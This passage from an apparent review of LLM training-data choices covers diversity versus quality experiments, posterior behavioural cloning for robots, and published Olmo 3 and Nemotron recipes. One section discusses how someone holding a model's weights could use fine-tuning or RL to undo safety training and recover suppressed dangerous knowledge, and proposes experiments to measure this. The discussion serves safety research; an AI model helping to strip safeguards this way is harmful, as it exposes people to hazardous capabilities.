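This is the most direct test of whether the stages need different data, but the diverse and high-quality sets differed in much more than diversity and quality. Twenty percent of a trillion tokens is 200 billion, while the high-quality set contains only about 12 billion, at about 10,000 tokens per example. The model given that set must therefore have trained on it roughly 17 times. The other model trained on less than two thirds of the diverse set, and only once. Some of the 9-point difference could therefore come from training on new text rather than repeated text.

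Pretraining also used sequences of 8,192 tokens, shorter than the average high-quality answer. The model would have seen many of these answers in pieces, with the question missing from the later ones. SFT used sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, which could hold most answers whole. The high-quality set may have done badly in pretraining partly because many of its answers were too long for the sequences.

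The SFT comparison had a different imbalance. It matched the number of examples, but 4.8 million high-quality examples contain about 48 billion tokens, while the same number of diverse examples contain about 2.6 billion. If each run used all its examples in full, the high-quality set provided about 18 times as much text.

Much of what "quality" meant here seems to be length. The long-answer set was selected from the diverse set by answer length alone. The model with diverse pretraining data averaged 42.7 after SFT on the long-answer set, compared with 32.8 after SFT on the full diverse set. The long answers are probably also more careful, but no one checked them for correctness or clarity. The best SFT set also depended on the skill being tested. On a test of following instructions, the models scored 54.6 after SFT on the diverse set and 43.6 after SFT on the high-quality set.

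Quality also mattered in pretraining. Adding the high-quality set to the diverse one made no difference immediately after pretraining, but it raised the average after SFT by more than 4 points. Either the good examples taught something that the easier tests didn't measure, or seeing the same examples again in SFT helped. Either way, someone choosing pretraining data by the base model's scores would have missed the benefit.

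Doubling SFT was also a weak test of whether a model can catch up. By the estimates above, the baseline with doubled SFT was trained on about 96 billion tokens of reasoning, while the model with the high-quality set in pretraining was trained on about 250 billion. A fairer test would train the baseline on the same 200 billion reasoning tokens after its general text, instead of mixing them into it.

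The experiment is therefore good evidence that a large amount of varied reasoning text in pretraining makes later SFT more productive, and that long, detailed solutions are better SFT examples for hard reasoning problems. Testing whether diversity itself matters more in one stage than the other would require datasets that differ only in how many kinds of problem they cover, with equal token counts, equal repetition and similar answers.

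### Imitation that leaves room for RL

A developer can also keep the data the same and change how the model imitates it. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025) studies robots, which often learn from a few dozen demonstrations or fewer. With so little data, ordinary behaviour cloning trains the robot to copy too closely whatever the demonstrator happened to do.

Suppose a robot can choose among five actions in some situation, and the demonstrations include that situation twice, with the same action both times. Behaviour cloning gives that action a probability of 100%. Even if another action would work better, the robot will never try it, so RL can't learn to use it. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that in some tasks this prevents RL from matching even the demonstrator.

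Their method asks what the demonstrator might have done, given how little the data show. If all behaviours are equally plausible beforehand, the estimated probability of action *a* in situation *s* is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{T(s,a)+1}{T(s)+A}$$

where *T*(*s*) counts the visits to the situation, *T*(*s*, *a*) counts the visits on which the demonstrator chose *a*, and *A* is the number of possible actions. After two visits, the repeated action gets 3/7, or 43%, and the others get 14% each. After 200 visits with the same choice every time, it gets 98%. Posterior behavioural cloning mixes this estimate with the ordinary one. With a weight of 0.2 on the new estimate, the repeated action in the two-visit case gets 89% and each alternative about 3%.

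Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would also keep every action possible, but it would cause mistakes where the demonstrations leave no doubt. Preserving performance would require so little randomness that finding a missing action can take an enormous number of attempts. Varying the randomness with uncertainty avoids most of this problem. The theory shows that, before RL, the new method performs as well as behaviour cloning up to a constant factor, and that no method that does so can guarantee much better coverage.

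Real robots make continuous movements instead of choosing among five options, so Wagenmaker and colleagues estimate uncertainty with a group of models, each trained on a different random resample of the demonstrations. They add noise to the recorded movements where the models' predictions disagree, then train the final policy on these noisy records with ordinary supervised training.

They tested the policies with several ways of learning from experience. In a version of Best-of-N, the robot practises, learns to estimate which movements lead to success, and then repeatedly samples several movements and makes the most promising one. These are the success rates on 16 simulated kitchen tasks:

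| Pretraining method | Before practice | After 1,000 practice attempts | After 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Same noise everywhere | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Noise where uncertain | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The three policies were almost equally good before practice, so their initial scores did not predict how much they would improve. The benefit was smaller on three simpler simulated tasks, at 2 to 13 points after 2,000 attempts. For a real robot arm trained on ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, practice raised the number of successes in 20 trials from 3 to 5 with behaviour cloning, and from 7 to 13 with the new method. Twenty trials is a small number, but the new method also did better on a second task, with 16 successes to 10 after practice.

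Wagenmaker and colleagues tested whether the wider range of movements helps the robot gather better experience or gives it more options to choose from afterwards. On a lifting task, they used one policy for practice and another for the final test. Practising with the behaviour-cloned policy and then choosing among the new policy's movements gave 82.7%, about the same as using the new policy for both. Swapping the two policies gave only 29.4%. The benefit therefore came from having better options to choose from, which is also how coverage helps Best-of-N in language models.

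Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether this problem affects language models. It may matter little in pretraining because the corpus is so large, but SFT on 1,000 examples is much closer to the robot's situation. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, SFT on one solution per problem reduced the benefit of RL, while SFT on about 23 solutions per problem gave a higher pass@32 than RL did. Adding solutions for problems where a language model has seen few approaches might help it in the same way that added noise helps robots.

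### Toxic text and dangerous knowledge

Broad coverage also preserves unwanted behaviour. The 4chan experiment described earlier suggests that this can be useful, since toxicity was easier to suppress in models trained on toxic text. Li and colleagues also found that these models kept more of their general abilities for a given reduction in toxicity. If a model has been trained on little toxic text, its representation of toxicity overlaps with those of other concepts, so suppressing toxicity also disturbs those concepts.

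A model's ability to recognise toxicity also depends on seeing toxic text in pretraining. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing this text made a model produce less toxic text but also made it worse at identifying toxicity. Filtering for quality, by contrast, made the model's output more toxic. A developer building a comment moderation tool would have good reason to keep toxic text in the pretraining data.

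The case for filtering rests on the possibility that post-training only hides what pretraining taught. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training on non-toxic text made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that some prompts could still bring it out. The paper also asked whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text it has seen. Li and colleagues measured how toxic their models were after detoxification, which doesn't show how easily someone could reverse the detoxification.

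For dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, the main concern is that post-training can be reversed. A single working set of instructions could do far more harm than an occasional rude reply. RL and repeated SFT can amplify rare behaviour, good or bad. In the parity example, nineteen rounds raised a method's share from one in a million to just over a third. Someone with a copy of the model's parameters could use the same process to recover knowledge that post-training had suppressed, or turn off the steering.

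Filtering the data before pretraining removes much of what such an attacker would amplify. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the filter may not need to be perfect, since RL failed to build on a setting that made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. But their models were tiny and the task was arithmetic. An attacker who already has the dangerous text can also train the model on it directly, and a capable model might work out the missing facts from ordinary biology, which a filter can't remove without making the model much less useful.

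The two positions are compatible if toxicity is mainly a tendency that a model must recognise and control, while the danger in hazardous knowledge comes from specific facts that most users never need. The choice of whether to include each kind of text in pretraining would then also depend on whether the developer keeps control of the model after release. To test this, researchers could pretrain matching models with and without each kind of text, apply the same safety training, and then try to undo it. They could measure how many examples and how much computation are needed to restore the unwanted behaviour, and how well each model recognises harmful requests. If toxic pretraining text made toxicity easier to suppress but also easier to restore, it would suit a model that stays on the developer's servers but not one that anyone can download.

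## What published training recipes show

A team that trains a model for release has to choose data for every stage at once and pay for all of it. Few developers publish those choices in full. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, did so for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) documents a much larger NVIDIA model, with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. (Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 2026, presents newer open models, but these are small base models with no post-training to compare.)

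| Stage | Amount | Main contents | Selection | Written by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Web pages 76%, academic PDFs 14%, code 7% | Rules, removal of duplicates, quality classifier | Little or none |
| Olmo 3 32B, mid-training | 100 billion tokens | Mathematics, code, questions and answers, reasoning, top-scoring web pages | Short trial runs for each source | 58% |
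| Olmo 3 32B, SFT | 2.25 million examples | Mathematics, code, chat, instruction-following, safety | Complete answers, correctness tests for some tasks, clear licences | Nearly all responses |
| Olmo 3 32B, RL | 750 steps, later 2,300 | Mathematics, code, instructions, chat | Challenging prompts | The model's own responses |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, first phase | 15 trillion tokens | Web pages 49%, plus code, mathematics, PDFs and 11 languages besides English | Better grades of web page only | Some web pages, all SFT-style text |
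| Nemotron 3 Ultra, second phase | 5 trillion tokens | Web pages 38%, more weight on highly rated sources | Quality ratings | Some web pages, all SFT-style text |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, SFT | About 70 billion tokens | Mathematics, code, software tasks, search, chat, safety | Tests, model judges, removal of bad habits | Most responses |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, RL | 16 responses per prompt | Over a dozen kinds of task | Trial scoring of prompts | The model's own responses |

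Even pretraining, the broadest stage, uses heavily filtered web data. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6% of them with rules on length, spam, repetition and language. Removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion. The final mix used 3.15 billion, or 1.2% of the original number, though many of the discarded documents were copies of ones Ai2 kept.

Ai2 then used a classifier to choose which pages to drop and which to repeat, with the best repeated up to seven times. The classifier's examples of good text came largely from collections of chats and instructions, so Ai2 was already favouring pages that resemble answers to questions. To set the balance of topics, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixtures and picked the proportions that led to the best predictions of the answers in its test suite. This greatly raised the share of science and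 software. Mathematical web pages appeared about 4.5 times each on average during training. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks, despite their good reputation, made up 0.04% of the mix, and about a third of their text went unused.

### Millions of demonstrations

Both developers used far more than the advised thousand excellent demonstrations. The SFT datasets whose sizes NVIDIA reports add up to about 9 million examples, and its 70 billion SFT tokens are over 90,000 times LIMA's total. Olmo 3 has 2.25 million examples but far fewer distinct questions, because its largest set pairs each mathematics question with 16 different solutions.

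Ai2 also tested whether SFT needs a variety of tasks. It started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 more from one category at a time. Adding examples of following precise instructions raised the score on a test of that skill from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a programming score from 35.4 to 25.0. Nearly every category helped on at least one test, so Ai2 kept part of each. The additions also made the dataset larger, but the gains were mostly on tests related to the added examples.

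In some of its chat data, NVIDIA deliberately left weak replies in the assistant's earlier turns and trained the model only on the last reply, which it had picked as the best of several. This teaches the model to respond well even when the conversation has already gone badly. For software tasks, NVIDIA discarded records in which the agent edited code without ever running the tests, because training on them would teach the model to skip testing, even if the code worked.

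Good demonstrations can also stop helping. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on solutions from Qwen3 32B, a strong model, made Olmo 3 worse. When they paired such solutions with worse ones and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better of each pair, it improved. This preference stage raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score from 66.2 to 70.7. The model could still learn from the difference between two answers, even though imitating the better one made it worse. Similarly, in Gan and colleagues' experiments, comparing solutions helped more than reweighting tokens.

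### The ratios between stages

NVIDIA packed its SFT conversations into 204,800 sequences of up to 294,912 tokens and 19,200 of up to 515,000. Multiplying these out gives the 70 billion tokens, and the following ratios:

| Stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra | Tokens | Tokens per SFT token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, first phase | 15 trillion | 213 |
| Pretraining, second phase | 5 trillion | 71 |
| Training on long documents | 33 billion | 0.5 |
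| SFT | 70 billion | 1 |

Pretraining therefore used about 285 times as many tokens as SFT. The SFT count includes users' messages and some padding, so the ratio of pretraining tokens to SFT tokens that the model learned to imitate is higher.

The number of RL prompts is easier to find for OLMo 2 than for its successor, Olmo 3. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's post-training used 939,000 SFT examples, 378,000 preference examples and 29,900 RL examples, or about 31 SFT examples for each RL example. Judged by these counts, RL looks like a small finishing step.

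Measured by computing time, however, RL was a substantial part of training. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 took 9.5 days on 512 processors and 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 processor-days. After the first release, Ai2 continued RL for another 21 days on 224 processors. This extension took 4,700 processor-days, 12% of the pretraining figure and about three times as much as mid-training, and consisted only of more passes over the same prompts. The AIME 2025 score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 and a score for following unusual instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while a chat score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Ai2 stopped because it ran short of computing power, before the gains had levelled off.

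As NVIDIA added more kinds of task to RL, each kind got a smaller share of every batch, so NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and used them as teachers. The main model writes a response, and the specialist for that kind of task scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. In this stage, one response per prompt worked as well as several, whereas NVIDIA's ordinary RL used 16. This is only weak evidence for the information account of RL, because GRPO would need several responses per prompt whether or not that account is correct.

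### Breadth first, selected data last

Nemotron 3 Ultra's two phases come from an earlier NVIDIA study. Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, in three ways:

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | Code | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source in proportion to its size | 49.8 | 19.6 | 25.0 | 45.2 |
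| Chosen proportions, random order | 56.5 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 51.1 |
| Same proportions, selected data last | 56.3 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 52.9 |

Choosing the proportions added 6 points to the average score, and changing the order added less than 2. The gain from order was almost entirely in mathematics and code, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, didn't improve.

Much of the study's reported move to higher-quality data was a change in subject matter. In its best schedule, mathematics rose from 2.9% of the first phase to 24% of the second, and web pages fell from 59% to 31%. The second phase worked best as the last 40% of training, but using it for only the last 10% gave an average score of 50.5, compared with 37.7 without it. Those runs differ in both the amount of mathematics and when it appears. Feng and colleagues also ran the schedule for 15 trillion tokens and got a much better model,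 but they didn't train a random-order model at that length, so their evidence about order comes from the shorter runs.

Mid-training compresses the same idea into a much shorter stretch. For Olmo 3 it took up less than 2% of all training tokens, and these were the scores of the 32-billion-parameter model:

| After | Mathematics | Code | Science, multiple choice | Other subjects, multiple choice |
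|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 72.3 | 80.6 |
| Mid-training | 69.7 | 39.7 | 75.6 | 85.7 |
| Training on long documents | 61.4 | 39.7 | 74.3 | 85.6 |

The data doesn't explain all of the rise after mid-training. Developers also lower the learning rate in this stage, which improves most models regardless of the data, and Ai2 averaged the parameters of two separate runs. A comparison of three mid-training mixes, each 100 billion tokens long, is better evidence about the data. The model trained on a mix without mathematics, code or reasoning scored 27.5 in mathematics, and the one trained on Ai2's final mix scored 57.3. A third model, trained on a mix with extra mathematics and code, reached 60.8, but it scored about 8 points lower than the final-mix model on general multiple-choice questions and 7 lower on open questions. There isn't room for everything at this stage, so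 developers have to choose data for particular abilities rather than for quality in general.

The mathematics gain also overstates what the model learned about mathematics. To make part of the mid-training data, Ai2 had a model write 100 problems similar to each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH collection. MATH also supplies one of the three tests in the mathematics average. NVIDIA similarly wrote new questions modelled on the training sets of many public benchmarks, and adding them to a 100-billion-token run raised a graduate-level science score from 30.8 to 41.9. Both developers tried to keep the test questions out of the training data, but practising on a test's style of question is likely to help more on that test than on real work.

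Mid-training was still clearly useful in late 2026. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA mid-trained Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, on 65.4 billion tokens about software work, including whole code repositories, bug reports with their fixes, and records of AI agents using tools. It then ran identical SFT on the versions from before and after mid-training. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 48.4% to 61.8% with one set of tools. On DeepSWE, a test of longer software tasks, it rose from 6.4% to 10.4%.

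Since the SFT was the same, mid-training must have caused the improvement, but the later version had also trained on 65.4 billion more tokens. A control run on the same amount of ordinary text would show how much the data selection mattered. Mid-training also lowered a score for handling texts of a million tokens to 33.5, and NVIDIA needed another 9 billion tokens of training to raise it to 81.0.

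### Where pretraining ends

Ai2 and NVIDIA both used instruction data before SFT, the stage where textbook descriptions place it. Ai2 kept such data out of pretraining proper, but instructions and worked reasoning made up 14% of its mid-training mix. NVIDIA included SFT-style questions and answers in Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining, citing work by Akter and colleagues on the benefits.

Ai2 tested how instruction and reasoning data affect the base model by running mid-training with and without them, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The average score was 50.7 with the data and 48.8 without it, and all six groups of tests improved, mathematics the most. The comparison used a mix made before Ai2 searched its data for leaked test questions. Ai2 later found that one of the worst sources of leaks was Flan, an older instruction collection built from benchmark data, which contained complete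 copies of some test and validation sets. Leaks may therefore explain part of the gain, though Ai2 found that they didn't raise scores on every test.

The stages did differ sharply on chat formatting. Ai2 could easily move the content of SFT data into mid-training, but not the special tokens that chat models use to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When Ai2 left these tokens in the instruction data during mid-training, the base model began printing them in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the grading software could no longer find the answer. When ordinary text replaced the tokens in the same layout, the score was 46.0. Ai2 removed both the tokens and the layout, separated the turns with blank lines, and left the chat format for SFT.

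Nemotron 3.5 Super went through so many intermediate stages that it is hard to say where pretraining ended. NVIDIA began with *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a model pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. Before SFT, it trained the model on another trillion tokens to match a larger model's probabilities, 100 billion to improve its Indian languages, 35 billion to extend the length of text it could handle, 65.4 billion on software, and 9 billion to repair the damage.

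A late stage can widen the training data to fill a gap in coverage, as well as narrow it to the best material. NVIDIA's stage for Indian languages kept the previous mixture for 90% of its tokens and used the other 10% for text that earlier training had lacked. Scores on five tests in Indian languages rose by 5 to 10 points, and NVIDIA saw no losses in English.

### Cost, licences and accidents

A recipe shows what a developer considered worth the expense. That is some evidence that the choices work, since a mistake could waste weeks on a thousand processors, but developers often make choices for reasons that have little to do with how models learn. Both developers kept general web text in the mix until SFT, and both put substantial resources into checking demonstrations.

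Ettinger and colleagues give two reasons for saving small, specialised datasets for mid-training. A few billion tokens can hardly affect a run of 6 trillion, and question-and-answer data raise test scores so much that other sources become hard to compare. These are sensible practical reasons, but they don't imply that a model learns less from such data early in pretraining. Akter and colleagues found large benefits from including reasoning data throughout pretraining.

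Licences also shaped the data. Ai2 found that SwallowCode, a dataset of rewritten computer code, worked well, but its licence was too restrictive, so Ai2 made its own version with the same procedure. In trial runs, the original raised a programming score by 10.3 points and the replacement by 5.0. NVIDIA kept only 21,700 of more than 97,000 recorded web searches from one public collection because the rest weren't cleared for commercial use. Licence terms can also carry over from one model to another. *EngGPT2* (2026) used NVIDIA's SFT-style pretraining data, which came partly from Qwen and DeepSeek models, and anyone who distributes a model trained on these data has to meet conditions in those companies' licences.

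Some of the numbers in published recipes partly reflect fixes for problems that came up during training. Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than four times as many parameters as Nemotron 3 Super but trained on 5 trillion fewer tokens. Its training became unstable around 16 trillion tokens, during the first phase, for reasons NVIDIA couldn't determine. Going back to 15 trillion and starting to lower the learning rate there avoided the problem, so NVIDIA shortened the run to 20 trillion. This is also why the second phase made up 25% of pretraining instead of the 40% that worked best in the 2024 study.

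Developers share data and models, so agreement between their recipes is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. Ai2's mid-training and SFT mixes both include NVIDIA data, and both Ai2 and NVIDIA used DeepSeek models to write some of their demonstrations. Where teams made their own choices, they often differed. The Chinese models GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 were trained on 100, 400 and 840 billion tokens, respectively, to extend the length of text they could handle, while a few other teams used fewer than 20 billion. Meta did this extension before mid-training for Llama 3.1, the Qwen team did it after mid-training, and GLM-4.5's developers did it after SFT. Several of these orders evidently work, and none of the recipes shows that its own order is the best.

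The most informative recipes are mostly unavailable. Feng and colleagues noted in 2024 that the developers of most advanced models disclosed neither their data mixtures nor the experiments behind them. Releasing a model's parameters doesn't make up for this missing information. For example, the final 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model scores close to Qwen3 32B on many reasoning tests, though it was trained on about a sixth as many tokens. Better data or differences in post-training could explain this. Outsiders can't compare the two models stage by stage because Qwen3 32B's developers haven't released its base model.
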